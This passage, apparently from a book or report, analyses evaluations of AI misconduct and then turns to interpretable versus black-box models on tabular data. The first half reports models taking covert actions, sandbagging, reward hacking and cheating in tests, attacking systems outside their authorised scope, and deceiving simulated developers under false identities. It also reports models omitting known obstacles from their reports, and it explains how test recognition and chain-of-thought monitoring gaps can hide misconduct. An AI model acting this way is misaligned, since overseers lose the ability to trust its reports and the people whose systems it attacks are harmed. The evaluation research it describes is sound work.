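In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a large test of this kind, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). It counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Examples include secretly breaking a rule and doing badly on a test on purpose. The email assistant's summary would count if the assistant knew that messages had been deleted and left this out, but not if it had not noticed.

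Covert actions are only a proxy for *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. A model might hide a mistake because its training rewarded reports of success, without any longer-term plan.

The test consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, or staged situations. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, took covert actions in about 13% of cases. The researchers then trained it by *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason about a set of written principles before it acts, in this case principles that forbade covert actions. After the training, o3's rate fell to 0.4%, and the rate for o4-mini, a smaller model, fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

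The researchers chose test environments very different from those used in training, because Goodhart's law would make these results nearly worthless if the models had been trained on the test situations. Rare serious failures still remained, and an average can hide where they occur. If all 26 evaluations had equal weight, a rate of 10% in one and zero in the rest would also give an average of about 0.4%.

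### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

The trained models may have become more honest, or they may have become better at noticing tests. Let $a$ be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, $m_1$ its rate of misconduct when it recognises one, and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{measured rate}=a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_0$$

A developer mostly cares about $m_0$, because it is the best guide to how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. But training can lower the measured rate by lowering $m_0$ or by raising $a$.

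Schoen and colleagues had good reason to worry about $a$, because evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. If a model never misbehaved when it recognised a test, and misbehaved 13% of the time otherwise, that rise would lower its measured rate of misconduct from 12.7% to 10.3%. For recognition alone to lower the rate to 0.4%, the model would have to recognise about 97% of the tests.

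So an awareness level of 20.6% could explain only a small part of a fall like o3's. However, researchers usually detect awareness by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

Schoen and colleagues altered the chain of thought to find out whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning described the situation as a test of alignment, and more common when it didn't. This is much better evidence than a correlation, which could arise because the tests that are easiest to recognise also offer the least incentive for misconduct. They conclude that they can't rule out recognition of the tests as part of the reason for the improvement.

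According to Digital Today, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recognised its ordinary tests as tests 99.72% of the time, which makes a recognition rate of 97% more plausible. If a model recognised tests 99.72% of the time, always behaved well when it did, and always misbehaved when it didn't, its measured rate of misconduct would be 0.28%, lower than that of the trained o3. Nobody has shown that any model behaves like this, but the test could not rule it out.

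### Tests that resemble ordinary use

One remedy is to make tests look like the model's normal work. In OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, which recreates the conditions of real use, GPT-5.2 identified the setting as a test 5.12% of the time. It misidentified real use as a test 5.38% of the time. The similar rates suggest that the model couldn't distinguish the simulation from real use.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 54,000 simulated tasks like those its staff give its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. If the monitor that raises these flags relies on the chain of thought, it may miss more of Astra's misconduct than of Sol's, and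 the true improvement would be smaller than reported.

Ordinary tasks also contain few serious temptations. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a sample of 54,000 tasks has only about a 5% chance of including a case. Staged tests can present rare situations often, but the more dramatic the situation, the more easily the model can recognise it as a test.

Hiding all the signs of a test is difficult. AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from other systems, and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

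Nor can a tester simply count how often models mention being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many and written about it less often. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI has accordingly renamed its own measure "verbalized metagaming", to make clear that it covers only what the model writes about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. (The discussion of text and language models returns to how far anyone can rely on this reasoning.)

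### Audits by other models

Writing and grading hundreds of scenarios by hand takes a long time, so developers increasingly leave both jobs to models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for such audits, which has three steps:

1. The tester writes a *seed instruction* that describes what to explore, such as whether a model will help to cover up a fraud.
2. An *auditor* model simulates the scenario and interacts with the target model over several turns.
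3. A *judge* model reads the transcript and scores it for various kinds of misconduct.

Anthropic tested 14 models with the first release of Petri, using 111 seed instructions, and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse. It has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder for models to recognise.

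An average score from such an audit has no obvious meaning outside it. If a tester doubles the number of scenarios about fraud, the average changes even though the model hasn't. Two models also don't face quite the same test, because the auditor's next message can depend on what the target has just done. Some conduct is also hard to classify. Petri's first release listed whistleblowing among the misaligned behaviours it found, but people disagree about whether an assistant that discovers a serious crime should report it. A model that never reported crimes would score better on this measure, even if some users thought it should report them.

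The best-documented failure of these audits is their lack of realism. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a *realism win rate* to measure how easy it is to tell Petri's transcripts from real ones. Indistinguishable transcripts would score about 50%. Petri's audits of coding tasks scored 4.6%. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to work with raised this to 32.8%.

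The audits tested for *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by rigging a program's tests. The rate of hacking did not change significantly when the audits became more realistic. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that poor realism had not distorted the rate much. But at 32.8%, the audits were still too easy to tell from real use, and a model may be less likely to hide reward hacking than more serious misconduct.

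The judge is another weak point because it can make more mistakes with one model than with another. Evaluators can check the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, as AISI did when it built a monitor to detect cheating.

### Cheating in capability tests

Some of the best evidence of misconduct comes from tests designed to measure something else. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a "flag" (a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated network) without breaking the stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Common examples are searching the internet for the solution and attacking a machine that isn't the target. AISI doesn't use the word to imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

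A monitoring model read the full record of each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it misses. Because it misses some, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. The Decoder lists them:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
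| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 runs out of 475, so its margin of error is about three percentage points either way if the runs were independent. Its rank among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between it and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

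When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Some seem to have misunderstood the rules, since they described a forbidden action as allowed. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, but in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

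Cheating also damages the capability measurement itself. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depends enormously on how METR scores the runs with cheating:

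| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first row follows METR's standard method. It may understate what Sol can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without one. The last row counts answers that Sol found without doing the work. Leaving out the runs where Sol took a shortcut removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a long time horizon. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

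More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which row to use, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. The first row estimates how much honest work Sol will finish. A reader worried about what Sol could do if it tried would need a new test in which cheating is impossible.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It added that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they could have learned to hide it. A low rate is usually taken as a good sign, and a developer would struggle to satisfy a tester who was alarmed by both high and low rates. METR answers that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better.

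### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

In September 2026, AISI reported a test of whether models would attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack* in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. In this kind of attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own systems.

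Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation that put no real system at risk. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, and Astra then proposed an attack on targets outside the test's scope. Its conduct included inventing identities to deceive the simulated developers and posting comments under false names to dispute correct security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity.

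If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both rates is 48 each, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. A gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance. But if GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in 48 runs, its true rate could still be about 6%, so the test would not clearly separate it from Sol. Other evidence does point to a difference between those two. OpenAI itself found that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

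The rate of completed attacks also depends on both willingness and skill, which Everitt and colleagues tried to separate in their tests of goal-directedness. A less capable model might start just as many attacks but fail to finish them. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the two older models, so skill at finishing attacks probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

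Astra may not always have known that it was out of bounds. It often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. A judge could reasonably be more lenient towards those runs than towards runs in which it never asked. When AISI gave stricter instructions that explicitly limited the scope to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, which is harder to excuse.

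OpenAI had reported an almost opposite result a few weeks earlier. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

Sol's rates of 48% for going out of scope and 6.3% for completing a whole attack are consistent, because going out of scope is much easier. This can't explain Astra's results, because every attack it completed on an outside target was also a departure from its scope. Its perfect conduct in OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's. OpenAI has since added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

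According to AISI, the main limitation of its result is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. In Schoen and colleagues' experiments, models that recognised a test of alignment behaved better. But a model that takes a cybersecurity exercise for a simulation may attack more freely, because it expects no one to get hurt. The 29.2% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of what Astra, with its safeguards off, would do on a real network.

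### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, several models mistook a real network for part of an exercise, or attacked it anyway. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models reached outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation can still do damage if its developers are wrong about the environment.

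To look for other cases, Anthropic searched past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as severe. The method can therefore detect incidents of this kind, but four cases are too few to estimate how many it would miss.

AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026. It tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks, this time with deliberate access to the internet. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, which quotes AISI's findings, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs (about 8%). Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier Mythos model had the lowest rate in AISI's cheating analysis, so that result would have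 been a poor guide to its successor's conduct here.

The programmer Simon Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off their cyber classifiers. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed to the incident.

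These are fair criticisms of the set-up, and they make the incident weaker evidence of misaligned goals. In the September simulation, Astra's attacks became occasional but did not stop when AISI removed the ambiguity about scope. That was a different model in a different environment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that unclear instructions are only part of the problem. In its October 2026 follow-up on Mythos 5, AISI calls what happened an alignment failure.

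In the best-known incident, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the head of Anthropic's frontier red team told his staff to remember it as the first true AI safety incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is the kind of conduct AISI had been counting as cheating, but on a much larger scale.

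The attack also weakens the reassurance METR gave on 26 June about OpenAI's ability to notice misconduct. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had made it public. METR had praised the monitoring of models that OpenAI's staff were using, whereas these agents were in an evaluation. But a developer that takes a week to notice a conspicuous attack might take much longer to notice a subtle one.

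Tests had therefore revealed the type of misconduct before the worst incidents, but not its scale or its targets. The rates of misconduct in tests also can't be checked against real-world rates, because nobody knows how many opportunities to misbehave the models had outside tests, and an incident becomes known only if someone detects and discloses it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers now use staged tests to decide whether to go ahead with a model. OpenAI requires models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them widely. It also paused a large training run over the summer and restarted it on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements.

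The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its public release, planned for October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The news came on 28 September, the day AISI published its results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

That earlier model stayed on the market despite completing attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs. The two decisions may still be consistent, because AISI had switched off safeguards that customers can't, and OpenAI also monitors what Astra does with its tools. But they show that a rate of misconduct isn't enough to base such a decision on. A developer also has to judge what misconduct the safeguards will catch and how much harm the misconduct they miss could do.

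OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed seven weeks later and covers two newer models. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If these omissions are deliberate, they are covert actions as Schoen and colleagues define the term. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

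The blogger argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. Under the formula for the measured rate, he would be right if, for example, a model never misbehaved in tests it recognised and its measured rate stayed at 5% while the share of tests it recognised rose from 50% to 75%. Its rate of misconduct in the tests it didn't recognise would then have doubled, from 10% to 20%. Nobody has published the numbers needed for this calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra. More signs of awareness may only mean that the model more often writes that it is being tested.

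## Interpretable and black-box models on tabular data

A misconduct rate is hard to interpret if the system may have recognised the test. Reading the model itself would give a different kind of evidence, but that is possible only if the model is interpretable. Researchers have argued for decades about how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. Much of the argument concerns *tabular data*, which come in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. For example, each row might describe a hospital patient, with columns for age, temperature and blood test results.

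### Two views of the trade-off

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a similar view when it announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Its announcement included a chart in which the methods that are easier to explain perform worse.

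Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that this chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that neural networks and random forests often do no better than a short list of rules when a table's columns are meaningful and its data is well prepared.

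She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The significant gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but according to Rudin, a list of three rules that uses only age and past crimes is equally accurate. COMPAS may also do worse in court than in a test on error-free data. If people mistype 1% of the inputs, a form with 130 of them has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one mistake.

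The COMPAS example shows that one black box is unnecessary, but a better black box might still predict more accurately than the three rules. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes application that needs a black box, though she has worked mostly in fields where the data has meaningful columns, such as criminal justice, energy and credit. She also points out that journals and conferences often reject papers that report no improvement, which encourages researchers to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. This is a good reason to distrust reports that black boxes are much more accurate, but researchers who develop interpretable models have the same incentive.

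Breiman and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Breiman claims that more interpretable models are generally less accurate, while Rudin argues, mainly about structured data, that they don't have to be.

### What a restriction can cost or gain

An interpretable model can outperform a black-box model that a developer trains on limited data, though not the best possible model.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse this case without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has judged each model in a class $\mathcal{H}$ to be interpretable or not, and call the interpretable ones $\mathcal{H}_I$. They then split a trained model's error rate into two parts:

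- *Approximation error* is the error of the best model in the class. Let this be $R^\star(\mathcal{H})$.
- *Estimation error* is the additional error that arises because the developer chose a model using a limited sample. Let this be $E(\mathcal{H})$.

Requiring an interpretable model therefore changes the error rate by

$$\big[R^\star(\mathcal{H}_I)-R^\star(\mathcal{H})\big]-\big[E(\mathcal{H})-E(\mathcal{H}_I)\big]$$

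The first bracket can't be negative. The second is often positive, because a larger class offers more ways to fit accidents in the data. If it exceeds the first, the interpretable model is more accurate. With made-up numbers:

| Training data | Class | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 patients | Any model | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 500 patients | Interpretable | 11% | 1% | 12% |
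| 100,000 patients | Any model | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 100,000 patients | Interpretable | 11% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

Interpretability gains two percentage points with 500 patients and costs 0.9 points with 100,000.

The standard upper bound on estimation error is proportional to $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $C$ measures how many different patterns the class can fit. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. With enough data, both estimation errors almost disappear and only the difference in approximation error remains.

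Small datasets don't always favour the restricted class, however. If the larger class contains an almost perfect model, its bound can shrink in proportion to $C/m$ instead of $\sqrt{C/m}$. Suppose $C/m$ is 0.01 for the larger class and 0.0025 for the interpretable one, which contains no such model. Ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.01 and $\sqrt{0.0025}=0.05$, so the larger class has the tighter bound.

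Finding an interpretable model can also take more computing time. Suppose a model predicts "yes" if a case satisfies at least one of three rules, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Finding such a model is computationally intractable under a standard assumption, even if one fits the data perfectly. But the same model can be rewritten as a long list of "or" statements that must all hold, each with three conditions, and such a list is easy to learn. With 50 yes-or-no columns, there are $(2\times 50)^3$, or a million, statements to consider. The developer gets an accurate model quickly, but it may be too long for anyone to follow.

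This analysis requires that people judge which models are interpretable independently of the training data. In practice, people may train a model first and then decide whether they can understand it, a case that Dziugaite and colleagues leave open.

### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) gives a condition for a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy: none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends partly on how many accurate models there are.

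The *Rashomon set*, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. If the best model has an error rate of 10% and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes all models with error rates up to 11%. Two models that each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong may disagree on as many as 20% of all cases.

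The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose the class has 1,000 simple models, and simplicity is unrelated to accuracy. If the ratio is 1%, the chance that at least one simple model is accurate is 1 − 0.99^1000, or over 99.99%. If the ratio is 0.01%, the chance is about 10%.

This calculation is only an illustration, because simple models may be systematically worse. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, proves under certain assumptions that the set contains simpler models. Roughly, the set must be large enough to include models that simpler ones can closely approximate.

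Noise in the data makes it more likely that a simple model will perform as well as a complex one. If patients with identical records have different outcomes, no model can predict all of them, and much of what a complex model could learn is accidental. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that developers who suspect any noise should expect simpler models to do well. It also measured the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that perform well, on 19 datasets and found that it fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

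Developers usually can't calculate the ratio for a large class. Rudin suggests checking instead whether very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data. If they do, a simple accurate model may exist, but this isn't guaranteed, and such a model can be difficult to find.

Poor search methods can make interpretability look more costly than it is. Older methods for building trees add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 where five would do. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three rules for predicting arrests, instead minimises

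$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. It can prove that no other rule list has a lower total of training error and rule penalties. If the resulting list is inaccurate, the developer knows that the cause is the restriction to short rule lists and not a failure of the search.

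### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and revisits the data.

Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an *AUC* of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

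One model made of readable rules learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed people with asthma.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

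Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried *generalised additive models* on data from 14,199 of these patients. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Their version, GA2M, also includes some terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f$ is a curve or a heat map that a doctor can look at. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. In the pneumonia model, being 86 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else is average, a patient with both has a total of at least −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of at least about 30%.

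Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. That training set had 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. The AUCs were as follows:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
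| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

GA2M scored highest on pneumonia. On readmission, it practically tied with *boosted trees*, a black box made of many trees that correct each other's errors. Caruana and colleagues don't list a score for a neural network, but they say earlier neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset, which would put them near 0.86, about level with GA2M. The pneumonia test set had only 4,352 patients, of whom probably around 470 died, so differences of less than 0.01 could be due to chance.

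GA2M also learned the asthma pattern, but as a separate term that anyone could see. A doctor could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too got faster or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk by Caruana, the 1990s researchers had missed the chest pain pattern because their rule-based model never learned it.

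Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. The test measures how well the model predicts deaths under the care that patients actually got. The hospital instead needs an estimate of the risk to patients who might be sent home. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that the uncorrected model is good for a health insurer, whose costs depend on the care patients get. Comparing AUCs therefore misses the main benefit of interpretability in this case, which was to reveal that the test did not measure the risk the hospital needed to know.

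### Comparisons across many datasets

Two medical datasets can't show how large the gap usually is. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common models on 20 tabular datasets. Five of the common models were black boxes, including forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and the other two were interpretable (*Rethinking GA2Ms*, 2026). The experiment took 68,500 runs, an average of about 245 for each model on each dataset, which reduces the risk that one group did better only because of more careful tuning.

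Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no *strict* trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This is a modest claim, because it requires only a few datasets on which an additive model matches the best black box. Interpretable models could still perform slightly worse on average, or much worse on some datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) warns that many comparisons use a few hand-picked datasets, so their results may not generalise.

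A broader test used all 90 two-class datasets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, a public collection. It compared black boxes with interpretable models (decision trees, rule lists and logistic regression) limited to seven elements each, such as rules or coefficients. It scored the models by F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

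The best black-box model beat the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The difference was small on most datasets but very large on a few, and the interpretable models were far better on a few others. An average would hide this variation, and a developer can't assume that the difference will be small on a new dataset.

Some properties of the data helped predict the gap. Black boxes had a greater advantage when a straight boundary could not separate the two classes well. Their advantage was smaller when more of the data was irrelevant to the prediction, which fits the argument about noise and Rashomon sets.

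Two features of this test probably favoured black boxes. For each dataset, the researchers picked the winner on each side by its score on the test data. The black boxes had more candidates, because trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements also counted as black boxes, so their best score was more likely to be due to luck. The test also left out additive models. GA2M's pneumonia model, with 56 terms, would have far exceeded the limit of seven. The test therefore measures how much performance is lost by requiring a *tiny* model.

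Developers can sometimes reduce that loss of accuracy by training the small model on a black box's predictions instead of the original labels. This improved the small models slightly on average, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. It made no significant difference on datasets where the small models already matched or beat the black box.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, while additive models remained competitive on smaller ones. This is roughly what the theory of estimation error predicts. The networks' advantage also narrowed over time.

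*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's earlier finding that simple models often have over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Losing the rest may be trivial for a shop's sales forecast but unacceptable for a test that screens millions of people for cancer.

Newer black-box models could widen the accuracy gap again. *TabPFN* is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. In 2025, its developers reported that it outperformed earlier methods, including carefully tuned boosted trees, on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Prior training gives TabPFN information that the new table lacks, so it can do well even if small datasets otherwise favour simple models. Neither Kruschel and colleagues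 nor the 90-dataset test included TabPFN, so their results can't show how additive models would compare with it.

Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This comparison is a better guide for a particular decision than any average across datasets, provided the organisation makes a serious effort to train the interpretable model.

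### Measuring whether people understand a model

All these comparisons measure accuracy on test data, but most infer interpretability from the model's type or size. The seven-element limit in the 90-dataset test comes from psychological research on how many items people can keep in mind at once. Model type alone is a poor guide to interpretability, because a decision tree with 1,000 leaves is harder to follow than one with five.

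*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) instead counts three things:

- How many features the model uses.
- How many pairs of features interact.
- How many features have an effect that sometimes rises and sometimes falls.

In one example, models predict days with high ozone levels from a dataset with 72 features. A model that uses one feature has an AUC of 0.802. A model that uses five features and no interactions reaches 0.878, close to the AUC of a black box optimised only for performance.

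Which model is simpler can depend on which count is used. One ozone model uses three features, all with effects that change direction. Another uses six features, some of which interact, but their effects never change direction. Finding out which model is easier to understand would require a test with people.

The GA2M model for hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, and nobody will study that many graphs. Caruana and colleagues still call it intelligible, because a doctor can sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's risk and read the most important. These terms may explain that patient's prediction well, but a reviewer who reads only the top few could miss a harmful pattern that affects other patients.

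*Research paper published in IJIM*, an announcement from the German university OVGU, describes a study of how well users think they understand different algorithms. The algorithms fell into three groups rather than along a smooth curve like DARPA's, and an algorithm's theoretical interpretability did not determine how well users felt they understood it.

Professionals may accept a real loss of accuracy in exchange for a model they can explain. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, gave cost experts at a German car maker a task similar to their own work, estimating what a new product would cost. Boosted trees were the most accurate model and the hardest to explain, and the experts preferred them in only a few situations. Explainability mattered more to them early in development and when a project was unpredictable. They needed to check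 the estimates and defend them to colleagues. This is evidence of a trade-off in practice and of how people resolve it, but preferring a model doesn't show that someone understands it.

Bell and co-authors tested understanding more directly in 2022, in two public policy settings. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important feature, and say how well they thought they understood it. Black-box models were about as explainable to these users as interpretable ones, possibly because extra information about a model confused people. A developer who gives up accuracy for an interpretable model may therefore not improve users' understanding.

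Even people who understand a model may not notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors showed people a simple model's estimates of New York apartment prices, and let only some of them see how the model weighted each feature. Those who saw the weights of a model with only two features were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing a model's weights made people worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

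The apartment experiment and the pneumonia case involved different tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In the pneumonia case, Caruana and colleagues were experts who read a whole model looking for strange patterns, and they found a deadly mistake. The participants in the apartment experiment judged one prediction at a time and had no particular reason to suspect a fault. A security reviewer's job is closer to what Caruana and colleagues did. Researchers could test whether interpretable models help with that job by planting known faults in interpretable and black-box models, giving reviewers the same amount of time with each, and counting how many faults they find.

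## The cost of interpretability in text and language models

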